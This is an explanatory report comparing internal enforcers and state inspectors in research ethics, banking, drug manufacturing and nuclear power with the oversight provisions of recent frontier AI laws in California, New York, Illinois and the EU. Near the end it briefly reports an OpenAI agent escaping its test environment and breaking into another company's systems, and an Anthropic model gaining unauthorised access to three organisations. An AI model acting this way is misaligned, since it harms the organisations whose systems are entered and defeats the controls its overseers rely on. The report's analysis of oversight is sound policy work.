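# Mandated Self-Governance and Direct State Inspection of Frontier AI Developers

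## How internal committees and state inspectors enforce rules

A government can enforce safety rules by making organisations police themselves or by sending officials to check. Under *mandated self-governance*, the law requires an organisation to have safety rules and makes a body inside it responsible for enforcing them. That body, the *internal enforcer*, may be a committee, a single officer or a department. Under *direct inspection*, state officials enter the premises, examine records and systems, and judge compliance themselves. Universities, banks and drug makers have worked under both arrangements for decades, and most of the evidence on how well each works comes from them.

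Lawmakers are now making this choice for artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, the *frontier developers*, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Recent laws in California and the European Union require them to describe, in a document usually called a *safety framework*, how they test for severe risks and what safeguards they apply. The laws leave most of the daily checking to the companies' own staff. An employee whose job is to delay a risky release works for the firm that loses money from the delay. A state inspector does not work for the firm, but few officials know how to test a frontier model, the companies hold the computers and the unreleased systems, and the models change within months. Experience in older fields can show how serious each of these weaknesses is.

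### The scale from self-policing to residence

Between a company that polices itself by choice and a state official with a desk in the building lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | The organisation's own staff, under rules it may drop | Nothing beyond the general law | A company's ethics pledge |
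| Mandated self-governance | An internal enforcer that the law requires | Imposes the duty and punishes neglect of it | A university's research ethics committee |
| Third-party audit | A private outside body, which the organisation may choose and pay or the state may assign | Requires the audit and may read the result | The yearly audit of a listed company's accounts |
| Periodic inspection | State officials on visits | Enters, examines and judges | A drug-plant inspection |
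| Resident inspectors | State officials with a permanent post on the site | Watches the work day by day | A nuclear power plant |

The scale measures how much of the checking the state does itself, not how strict the checking is. A drug maker's own quality staff look at every batch, while an inspector who comes for a week every couple of years looks at a few. The internal enforcer therefore usually sees more, but the inspector is usually more independent of the organisation. Resident inspectors are an attempt to get both advantages, though working among the same colleagues every day may weaken their independence. An *embedded evaluator*, a member of an outside, non-state body who works inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's, has a resident inspector's position without the state's powers.

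Some oversight bodies fit more than one category. For example, a university can outsource its ethics review to an organisation that runs committees for a fee, which makes the arrangement part self-governance and part third-party audit.

### What an observer would measure

Three things can go wrong with any enforcer, and people who argue about self-regulation often run them together.

*Capture* means that an enforcer, internal or state, comes to serve the interests of those it should check. An observer can check who appoints, pays and can dismiss the enforcer, and where inspectors work after they leave the state, but these facts show only an opportunity for capture. Decisions give better evidence. If a committee passes a flawed project more readily when a large grant depends on it, or if two auditors report different pollution readings from the same chimney according to who pays them, financial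 interests are influencing the enforcer's judgment. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since applicants learn what will pass and propose only that.

*Drift* means that rules or practice move away from their purpose over time without an open decision to change the purpose. Practice can become too lax, as when inspectors stop recording a fault they once always recorded, or strict to no purpose, as when a committee spends its meetings on the wording of forms. Measuring drift requires comparing how the same or similar cases are handled over a long period, such as the same protocol before the same committee some years apart, or the grades inspectors gave similar violations in different decades. When US departments revised their research rules in 2017 and dropped the yearly re-review of most low-risk studies, they gave their reasons in a published regulation, so a critic may call the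 change a mistake but not drift.

*Quality of enforcement* is how often the enforcer finds, reports and corrects real breaches, and how often it wrongly blocks harmless conduct. Consider an enforcer that makes N decisions, of which a share b involve a real breach. If it catches each breach with probability s and wrongly blocks each harmless case with probability f, then on average it catches N·b·s breaches and wrongly blocks N·(1−b)·f harmless cases. For example, if 2 percent of 1,000 decisions involve breaches, s is 80 percent and f is 5 percent, the enforcer catches 16 of the 20 breaches and wrongly blocks 49 harmless cases. If it reports three quarters of the breaches it catches, and managers correct three quarters of those reported, the organisation corrects only 9 of the 20 breaches, even though the enforcer caught 16.

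The same formula shows why enforcement records are hard to interpret. A published count of violations gives only the product of b and s. If the count halves, conduct may have improved or inspectors may have looked less carefully, and readers can't tell which from the count alone. Researchers address this by planting test cases whose right answer they know, by having a second, independent checker repeat the inspection, or by waiting to see what harm turns up later.

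### A research protocol before a review board

In American research on people, the *institutional review board*, or IRB, enforces the rules internally. Its legal basis is the Common Rule, a policy that many federal departments have jointly adopted. The version codified by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers all human-subjects research that an adopting department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, apart from a list of exempt categories. It does not count journalism, oral history or public-health surveillance as research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has parallel rules for trials of the products it regulates. As published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, these rules give boards the same powers and voting rule.

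Suppose a university psychiatrist with a federal grant wants to test a new dosing schedule for a sleeping drug on sixty patients and sends the protocol and consent form to the review board. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the board to have at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one who has no affiliation with the university, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review. Because this rule concerns interests in a particular project, the usual reading is that it does not disqualify professors for their general stake in the university's grant income, and four out of five members can be colleagues of the applicant.

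Someone must then decide how much review the study needs. Research with no more than *minimal risk*, meaning harm or discomfort no more likely or greater than in daily life or a routine examination, can get expedited review if it falls in a listed category. The chair or one experienced member then reviews the study alone and can approve it, but only the full board can reject it. The sleeping-drug trial carries more than minimal risk, so it goes to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of the members must be present, including a non-scientist.

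Before IRB members may approve a study, the regulation requires them to find that it meets several conditions. The study must minimise risk through sound design, and the remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to the likely benefit to patients and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The selection of patients must be equitable, and their consent must be informed and documented. Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for monitoring incoming data for signs of harm and for protecting privacy. The board's role is limited to protecting the people in the study, and it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

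Boards seldom need to refuse a study, because they can demand changes as a condition of approval. This one might tell the psychiatrist to exclude patients with liver disease and to describe next-day drowsiness in plainer words. Once the psychiatrist agrees, the study needs a majority vote of the members present. If the board refuses, it must give written reasons and let the psychiatrist respond. University officials can still stop an approved study, but they may not let one proceed without the board's approval. This veto is unusually strong for a body that the university may appoint, house and staff.

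The board has less control over a study after approving it. It must review a study of this kind at least once a year, until only data analysis or follow-up from ordinary care remains. The psychiatrist must report proposed changes before making them, except to remove an immediate hazard, and the board's procedures must ensure that unexpected problems are reported promptly to the university and the federal government. The board may send someone to observe the consent process or the research itself, and it can suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. But much of this oversight depends on what the investigator reports. HHS requires each board to have a procedure for deciding which projects need verification from sources other than the investigators, which implies that the board can rely on the investigators' account for the others.

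### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

Banks have a different kind of internal enforcer, a person. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) is the main American law against money laundering, and regulators require every bank to run a programme for obeying it. The programme must have internal controls, independent testing, training and a designated compliance officer, according to FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, part of the manual that US bank regulators write jointly for their examiners through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. (AML stands for anti-money-laundering.)

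The board of directors must appoint the officer, whose title does not matter. Appointment alone does not satisfy the rule, because the board is also responsible for the officer's authority, independence and resources. FFIEC lists signs an examiner can use to judge all three. The examiner can check whether senior management asks for the officer's view before the bank enters a new country or launches a product. Other signs are a clear line of reporting to the board, enough skilled staff, working software, and freedom from undue influence by the business lines.

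Suppose a restaurant wholesaler deposits $9,400 in cash on each of four days within a fortnight. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and splitting a larger sum to stay below that threshold is an offence called structuring. The bank's software flags repeated deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, so an analyst gets an alert and opens the customer's file. If the wholesaler has always banked its weekly takings this way and sells mostly to food trucks, the analyst closes the alert. If its takings doubled in a month with no new customers, the alert becomes an investigation, and the investigator writes up the findings and recommends whether to file a *suspicious activity report*.

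The decision to report belongs to one person or a committee with final authority. A bank must report when transactions add up to $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal money, are designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or have no lawful purpose that it can find after examining the facts. It need not prove a crime, since investigation is the job of the police. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives the bank 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. That period begins when a reviewer has looked into the matter and concluded that the activity is suspicious, not when the software raises an alert. Because the manual requires only that the review take a "reasonable period of time", the bank's internal enforcer has a good deal of control over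 when its own filing period begins.

The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Nobody at the bank may tell the wholesaler about it, and the law protects the bank and its staff from civil suits for filing it. Management must notify the board of directors that it has filed reports, but if the suspect is the president or a director, the bank should not tell that person and should instead inform senior people who are not involved. The bank decides whether to close the account, even when the police ask it in writing to keep the account open.

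A compliance officer's strongest legal tool is a duty to report to the state. An IRB can forbid a study, but a compliance officer sends the government a confidential report while the customer, often a paying one, may carry on as before. Filing is easier for the officer than a veto would be, because it stops no business by itself. The temptation is to close alerts that should have been reported, and the records of those decisions have become thinner. The manual asks banks to document decisions to file and not to file, with the specific reason. FinCEN had earlier encouraged, but not required, records of decisions not to file. The regulators' October 2025 guidance, which takes precedence over the manual, lets banks choose whether to document a decision not to file. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) quotes the regulators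 as expecting that a short, concise statement will usually be enough for banks that do. This saves work on thousands of harmless alerts, but leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to check whether the officer closed the wrong ones.

Independent testers check the officer by examining whether the programme works. They report directly to the board or to a committee made up mainly of outside directors. The testers may be internal auditors, outside auditors, consultants or, in a small bank, staff with no part in the function being tested. A consultant who wrote the bank's procedures should not test them. No regulation sets how often testing must happen, but the FFIEC gives every 12 to 18 months as an example.

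### The release of a batch of tablets

Internal enforcers have the broadest authority in drug manufacturing. The FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR) requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and the finished drug. The unit also approves the procedures everyone else follows, and its authority covers drugs that another company makes for the firm under contract.

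The unit starts work on a batch of tablets before production begins. Each delivery of an ingredient stays in quarantine until the unit has had it sampled, tested or examined and has released it. As the workers mix, press, coat and pack, they fill in a *batch record*: the dates, the machines, the weight of every ingredient, the results of tests during production, the labels, and the name of each person who carried out or checked a significant step. They also record the actual yield as a percentage of what the recipe should produce.

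The firm holds the finished batch while the unit reads that record. Suppose the firm has set limits of 96 to 101 percent for the yield and the record shows 93. The regulation requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy. Tablets may have stuck in the press, in which case the rest are sound, or somebody may have weighed out too little of one ingredient, in which case every tablet in the batch may have the wrong strength. The investigators check the machine log, the scales, the laboratory results and the people on the shift. They must also investigate other batches and products that the same fault could have affected, including batches already on sale, and write down their conclusions and the follow-up.

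The unit then decides whether to approve or reject the batch. A laboratory must confirm that each batch meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. The unit must reject any batch that fails. The firm may reprocess the material and resubmit it, but the reprocessed material must meet the same standards. The firm may not release or distribute a batch until the unit approves its record.

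The quality unit has considerable authority, but the American regulation specifies little about its place in the company. It requires written responsibilities and adequate laboratories for the unit, and written notice to the firm's responsible officials of investigations, recalls and FDA findings. It does not place the head of quality near the board or protect them from dismissal, whereas the bank manual tries to do both for the compliance officer through its language on reporting lines. An FDA investigator can infer from the records that production managers overrule the quality unit, but the regulation contains no checklist for judging the unit's independence.

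The European Union has gone further by making the duty personal. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must have at least one *Qualified Person* permanently at its disposal, with a university education in pharmacy or a related science and practical experience in a licensed plant. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch was made and checked in accordance with the law and the drug's marketing authorisation, and no batch may go on sale without that entry. They can rely on tests and reviews done by others, but must sign personally. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects the duty. An American quality unit is accountable through the firm, whereas a Qualified Person risks their own professional standing. They can cite that risk when a manager presses them to release a batch early, although the employer still pays their salary.

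### What the inspector does

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an FDA investigator who presents credentials and a written notice of inspection may enter a drug plant at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits. The agency usually gives American plants no warning of routine inspections. It long gave foreign plants weeks of notice, partly because of travel and visas, but in May 2025 it announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad. If a firm delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats the drugs from that plant as adulterated, regardless of what they contain. The agency ranks plants by risk to decide which to inspect next, rather than inspecting them at fixed intervals.

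Inside the plant, the investigator walks the production floor, questions staff and pulls records. The manufacturing rules require the firm to keep batch records, in most cases for at least a year after the batch expires, and to have them ready for inspection and copying. The FDA divides a plant into six systems, such as materials, production and laboratory control, and even a full inspection covers only a selection of them, which always includes the quality system. Investigators spend much of the visit checking the work of the firm's quality unit, including whether it investigated odd yields and whether its explanations hold up.

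If the investigator sees significant problems, the visit ends with a *Form 483*, a list of observations that the investigator goes through with the plant's management. The form is not a final finding of violation. The firm normally has 15 business days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its reply before deciding what to do next. The investigator also writes a longer report, and the FDA then grades the inspection. *No Action Indicated* means the agency found nothing serious enough to pursue. *Voluntary Action Indicated* means it found objectionable conditions but leaves the firm to correct them. *Official Action Indicated* means it recommends regulatory action. Often this is a warning letter, which the FDA publishes, requesting a plan of correction within 15 working days. If that fails, the agency can block imports, withhold approval of new drugs from the plant, or go to court for a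 seizure or an injunction.

Several people handle a finding between the factory floor and the public letter, and each has discretion. An investigator may leave a fault off the form, and officials may soften the grade. This process is useful for measuring drift because the form, the grade and the letter are separate records.

Bank examination is more regular and far less public. Examiners conduct a full examination about every twelve months, or every eighteen at smaller banks in good condition, and they normally send a list of the documents they want in advance. They rate the bank from 1, the best, to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it a composite rating on the same scale. Failures in the bank's anti-money-laundering programme count against its management rating. The board receives the report and the rating, and the bank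 may not publish either.

Most of the actions that follow a bank examination are also confidential. Examiners can list matters that need the board's attention, and a regulator can have the bank sign a private memorandum promising to fix problems. Formal orders, which a regulator can enforce with fines, have mostly been public since 1989. The secrecy is meant to prevent news of a bad rating from starting a run on a bank that would otherwise recover. But outsiders see a bank's enforcement history mainly when its problems were serious enough for a formal order, which biases any study that relies on public records.

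Examiners deliberately limit how far they second-guess a bank's decisions about suspicious activity reports. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to concentrate on whether the bank has an effective process for making it. They may sample individual decisions to test that process. If the bank followed its procedures and chose not to file, examiners should not criticise it unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This protects honest officers, but it also means that a bank with orderly procedures and poor judgement can do well in an examination.

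Nuclear power has the closest form of inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each operating plant, and its long-standing practice is to assign at least two. They have an office on site and the same access as a regular employee, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Residents read the overnight logs, attend the morning planning meeting, walk through the control room and watch maintenance and tests, while visiting specialists inspect areas such as fire protection. The Commission moves residents on after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the plant, which implies that even this form of inspection is open to regulatory capture.

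### How the fields divide the work

Each of these fields combines self-governance with state inspection. An IRB must keep its protocols, correspondence and minutes, including the votes for and against, for at least three years and let federal officials inspect them at reasonable times. Drug inspectors rely on records that the manufacturer's quality unit has made and reviewed. Nuclear operators run their own programmes for finding and fixing faults, and resident inspectors spend part of their time checking whether those programmes work.

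Banking links self-governance and state inspection most explicitly. Examiners plan a visit around the bank's own risk assessment, and under FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* they write one themselves only if the bank's is missing or inadequate. They also obtain the independent testers' reports, with the working papers if needed. Under the 2025 community bank procedures of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, examiners can raise or lower their scrutiny partly according to how far they can rely on that testing (OCC 2025). Good self-governance therefore leads to lighter inspection. This arrangement works if examiners can tell whether the internal testing was good or just well written up.

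Under a long-standing policy, FDA investigators do not ask to read a drug firm's internal quality audits in routine inspections, although they can read its investigations of faulty batches. The reasoning is that auditors will write frankly only if inspectors won't read the audits. Bank examiners do read internal audits, at the risk that auditors will write them with the examiners in mind. The FDA's policy is meant to avoid that problem, but its investigators have to find for themselves any faults the auditors already found.

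The fields differ in how they divide enforcement between internal bodies and the state. In research ethics, internal boards do nearly all of it, and a federal official may not see a given board's files for years. In drug manufacturing, an internal unit decides on every batch and state inspectors check a sample. Bank examiners come on a fixed cycle but mostly judge process. At nuclear plants, state inspectors are present daily, but the operator still runs the reactor.

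The balance between internal and state enforcement can shift without anyone abolishing either. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for money-laundering programmes. One aim, according to its press release in Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*, is that examiners should not substitute their subjective judgement for a bank's reasonably designed programme. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking major action, a step that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a first. The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and leave aside isolated or technical ones. Banks would still have to appoint compliance officers and examiners would still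 visit, but enforcement would depend far more on whether the officers and independent testers get individual decisions right.

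## What frontier AI law leaves to the developers

A drug maker's quality unit tests each batch against specifications that a regulator has approved, and a review board applies conditions from a federal regulation. In frontier AI, American states have developers both write and enforce the rules. California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. Its main duties apply to a *large frontier developer*, a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and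 material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois built on California's text. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.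 Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and added a requirement for an outside audit.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission.

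| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The developer, on ten topics that the law lists | The developer, on the same topics "in detail"; a state office can add reporting rules | The developer, on the same topics | The Act sets the duties; the developer writes a framework to the Code's specifications or complies another way |
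| Who inside the company judges compliance? | Whoever the developer chooses | Whoever the developer chooses | Whoever the developer chooses; the auditor assesses that person's authority | Under the Code, different people own, monitor, oversee and audit the risk |
| Who outside checks? | Nobody, by legal duty | Nobody, by legal duty | A yearly auditor that the developer hires and pays | The AI Office; under the Code, usually independent evaluators as well |
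| What may the state see or demand? | Published documents, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours; ownership details | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Documents, information, access to the model, corrective measures, withdrawal or recall |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
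| When do duties begin? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for incident and transparency reports; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

In December 2026, therefore, only the Californian and European rules bind anyone.

### How a company's own document becomes binding

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. At that time, a company that broke its framework risked bad press and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers. SB 53 legally requires a developer to comply with its framework. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If the developer departs from the framework, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

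Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to install certain filters before releasing any model that scores above 60. A new model then scores 70, and the company releases it without the filters. Departing from the framework is itself a violation, so the attorney general does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. If the company had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the same release would probably not have been a violation.

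A precise promise thus exposes a developer to more legal risk than a vague one, which gives its lawyers a reason to rewrite commitments as descriptions. The small penalty weakens this incentive, but it also weakens the deterrent. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01 percent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. But SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so a court might treat each skipped test as a separate one. A lawsuit could also make embarrassing documents public, which some companies may fear more than the fine.

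### Weak frameworks and later revisions

California's main safeguard against an empty framework is a list of topics that the developer must cover. These include how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it reviews those safeguards before release, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. The list does not set a required level of safety. An analysis for the California State Assembly found that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and requires developers to explain only "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company could set a very high threshold, or state that it uses no outside assessors, and still comply.

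New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded somewhat more strictly than California's law. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The RAISE Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and authorises it to write rules. Those rules could address frameworks too vague to test, for example by defining how much detail is enough. But the Act's examples of such rules all concern reporting and publication, and a rule that set a maximum level of risk would likely be challenged in court.

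Developers can also weaken a framework after publishing it, and several have revised theirs. All three states require a yearly review. If a developer makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need the state's permission, so it could relax a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have stopped, and publish its reasons three weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the old version was binding until the developer published the new one, but the statutes do not settle the point. By contrast, a psychiatrist who wants to change an approved study normally needs the review board's approval first.

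The justification gives critics a basis for challenging a revision, because the ban on false statements about risk management applies to the justification too. It also makes a published revision an open change of policy rather than drift. Drift could still occur through changes that the developer does not consider material, such as making a test easier or interpreting its result more loosely. The developer itself decides what is material, and in California and New York no outsider has a duty to review that decision.

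The European Code demands more of a framework's content than California's law does. A signatory must define tiers of risk in measurable terms, explain why the tier it accepts is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The company still chooses the tiers, but it must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, access to the framework and to each update within five business days of confirming it. The duty to mitigate systemic risk also comes from the AI Act itself, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework can still be in breach, whereas California cannot penalise a developer just for having one.

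### The internal enforcer

Section 22757.12 of California's code requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" and leaves the rest to the company. A review board can forbid a study and a quality unit can reject a batch, but no American frontier AI law gives anyone inside a developer a similar power over a release. None of these laws requires a named officer, a reporting line to the board of directors or a minimum budget. The chief executive who wants to release a model could therefore also be the person who decides whether it meets the framework.

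California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports each quarter to officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois requires a similar channel but did not adopt that burden of proof, and the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions. Such rules make it safer for employees to inform the state, perhaps after a model's release, but don't give them the power to stop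 the release.

The Code covers a company's internal organisation in much more detail. Its commitment on allocating responsibility divides risk management among four roles, an arrangement that banks call the three lines of defence under a board. Executives who run research or products *own* the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, *monitors* how the company manages those risks and may not also run research or product development. A board committee or another independent body *oversees* both. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides *assurance* by checking whether the process is adequate and reporting to the overseers. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

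The Code comes closer than anything else in frontier AI law to making internal audit a duty, but it is voluntary, and the AI Act does not itself require model providers to have an internal auditor. The AI Office will presume that the Code's arrangement is sufficient, but even signatories may use another that suits the company. Separating the risk officer from the research executives addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. But the risk officer has no veto, and the auditor mostly examines the process, as a bank's independent tester does.

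Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail each year, including how it has designated and empowered the senior people responsible. If the safety chief has no power, the auditor can report that, and the developer must publish the report, subject to redactions. The Act does not require the developer to give the chief any power.

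### Trust, verification and hired auditors

The American approach is called *trust but verify*, a phrase from a report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective practices, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so lawmakers trust them to design their own safeguards and require them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then verify. This is a reasonable defence of self-written frameworks, because nobody can yet specify a safe frontier model as a pharmacopoeia specifies a tablet.

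SB 53 does much less about verification. It gives the state no right to enter a developer's offices, test a model or read the unredacted version of a published document, although the company must keep that version for five years. The attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or on disclosure in a lawsuit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Their careers suggest that few people have the expertise to do this. Since working on the report, one of the writers has joined the California office that receives the companies' safety reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

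Legislators in California and New York tried to require outside evaluators. California's SB 53 gained a duty to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025, but the final text dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included a similar duty, which met fierce opposition and does not appear in the signed text. The remaining duty is to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and developers may report that none did.

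Illinois kept the duty to hire an outside auditor every year, which applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read those documents on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the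 redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Under the Illinois law, an independent auditor checks each year whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, but another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), more accurately calls the requirement an annual compliance audit. If the framework sets a threshold far too high and the company tested against it as promised, the auditor can report substantial compliance without testing the model.

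The ban on result-dependent fees also leaves the most familiar conflict of interest in place, because the developer chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year. The officials who bring enforcement actions are entitled only to a report that the developer has redacted. The Act's drafters evidently foresaw that the state might obtain unredacted reports and working papers, because the Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, but no provision entitles the state to them. Bank examiners, by contrast, can obtain the testers' working papers.

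California has since begun to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate *independent verification organisations* with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedure for suspending it. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not make an audit a condition of developing or running a model.

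Developers might still volunteer for audits to strengthen their position in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant to the case but not conclusive. A jury could treat the audit as evidence of care, and insurers and large customers might start asking for one too. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission an audit, so the companies that most need checking are the least likely to be audited.

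AB 1405, the companion law, requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct an audit of AI controls that state law requires. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. The legislature loosened the independence rules, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can pursue a job at the developer once the report is finished. The first Illinois audits are due a year before California's registry must open, and Illinois has no licensing scheme of its own.

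### What the European AI Office can demand

The AI Office has the only powers in these four regimes that resemble direct inspection. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a provider to supply documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require corrective measures and, in serious cases, make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request.

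These articles let officials examine a model and request records. None of them lets officials enter the company's offices, question staff there or read the logs of an experiment as it runs.

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use formal powers when these do not resolve its concerns. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers and that some concerned safety and others copyright.

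Further requests became public in October, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office found the documents both developers had volunteered insufficient and asked them about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had already warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By early December the Office was publicly known to have used only the first of its powers, the request for information.

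The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, do not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Staffing is a more immediate limit. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Office is short of testers, it will depend on documents that the companies write, regardless of its powers under Article 92. But it has also opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work for a developer to report violations, and a separate complaints channel for businesses that build on a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

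### Models that stay inside the company

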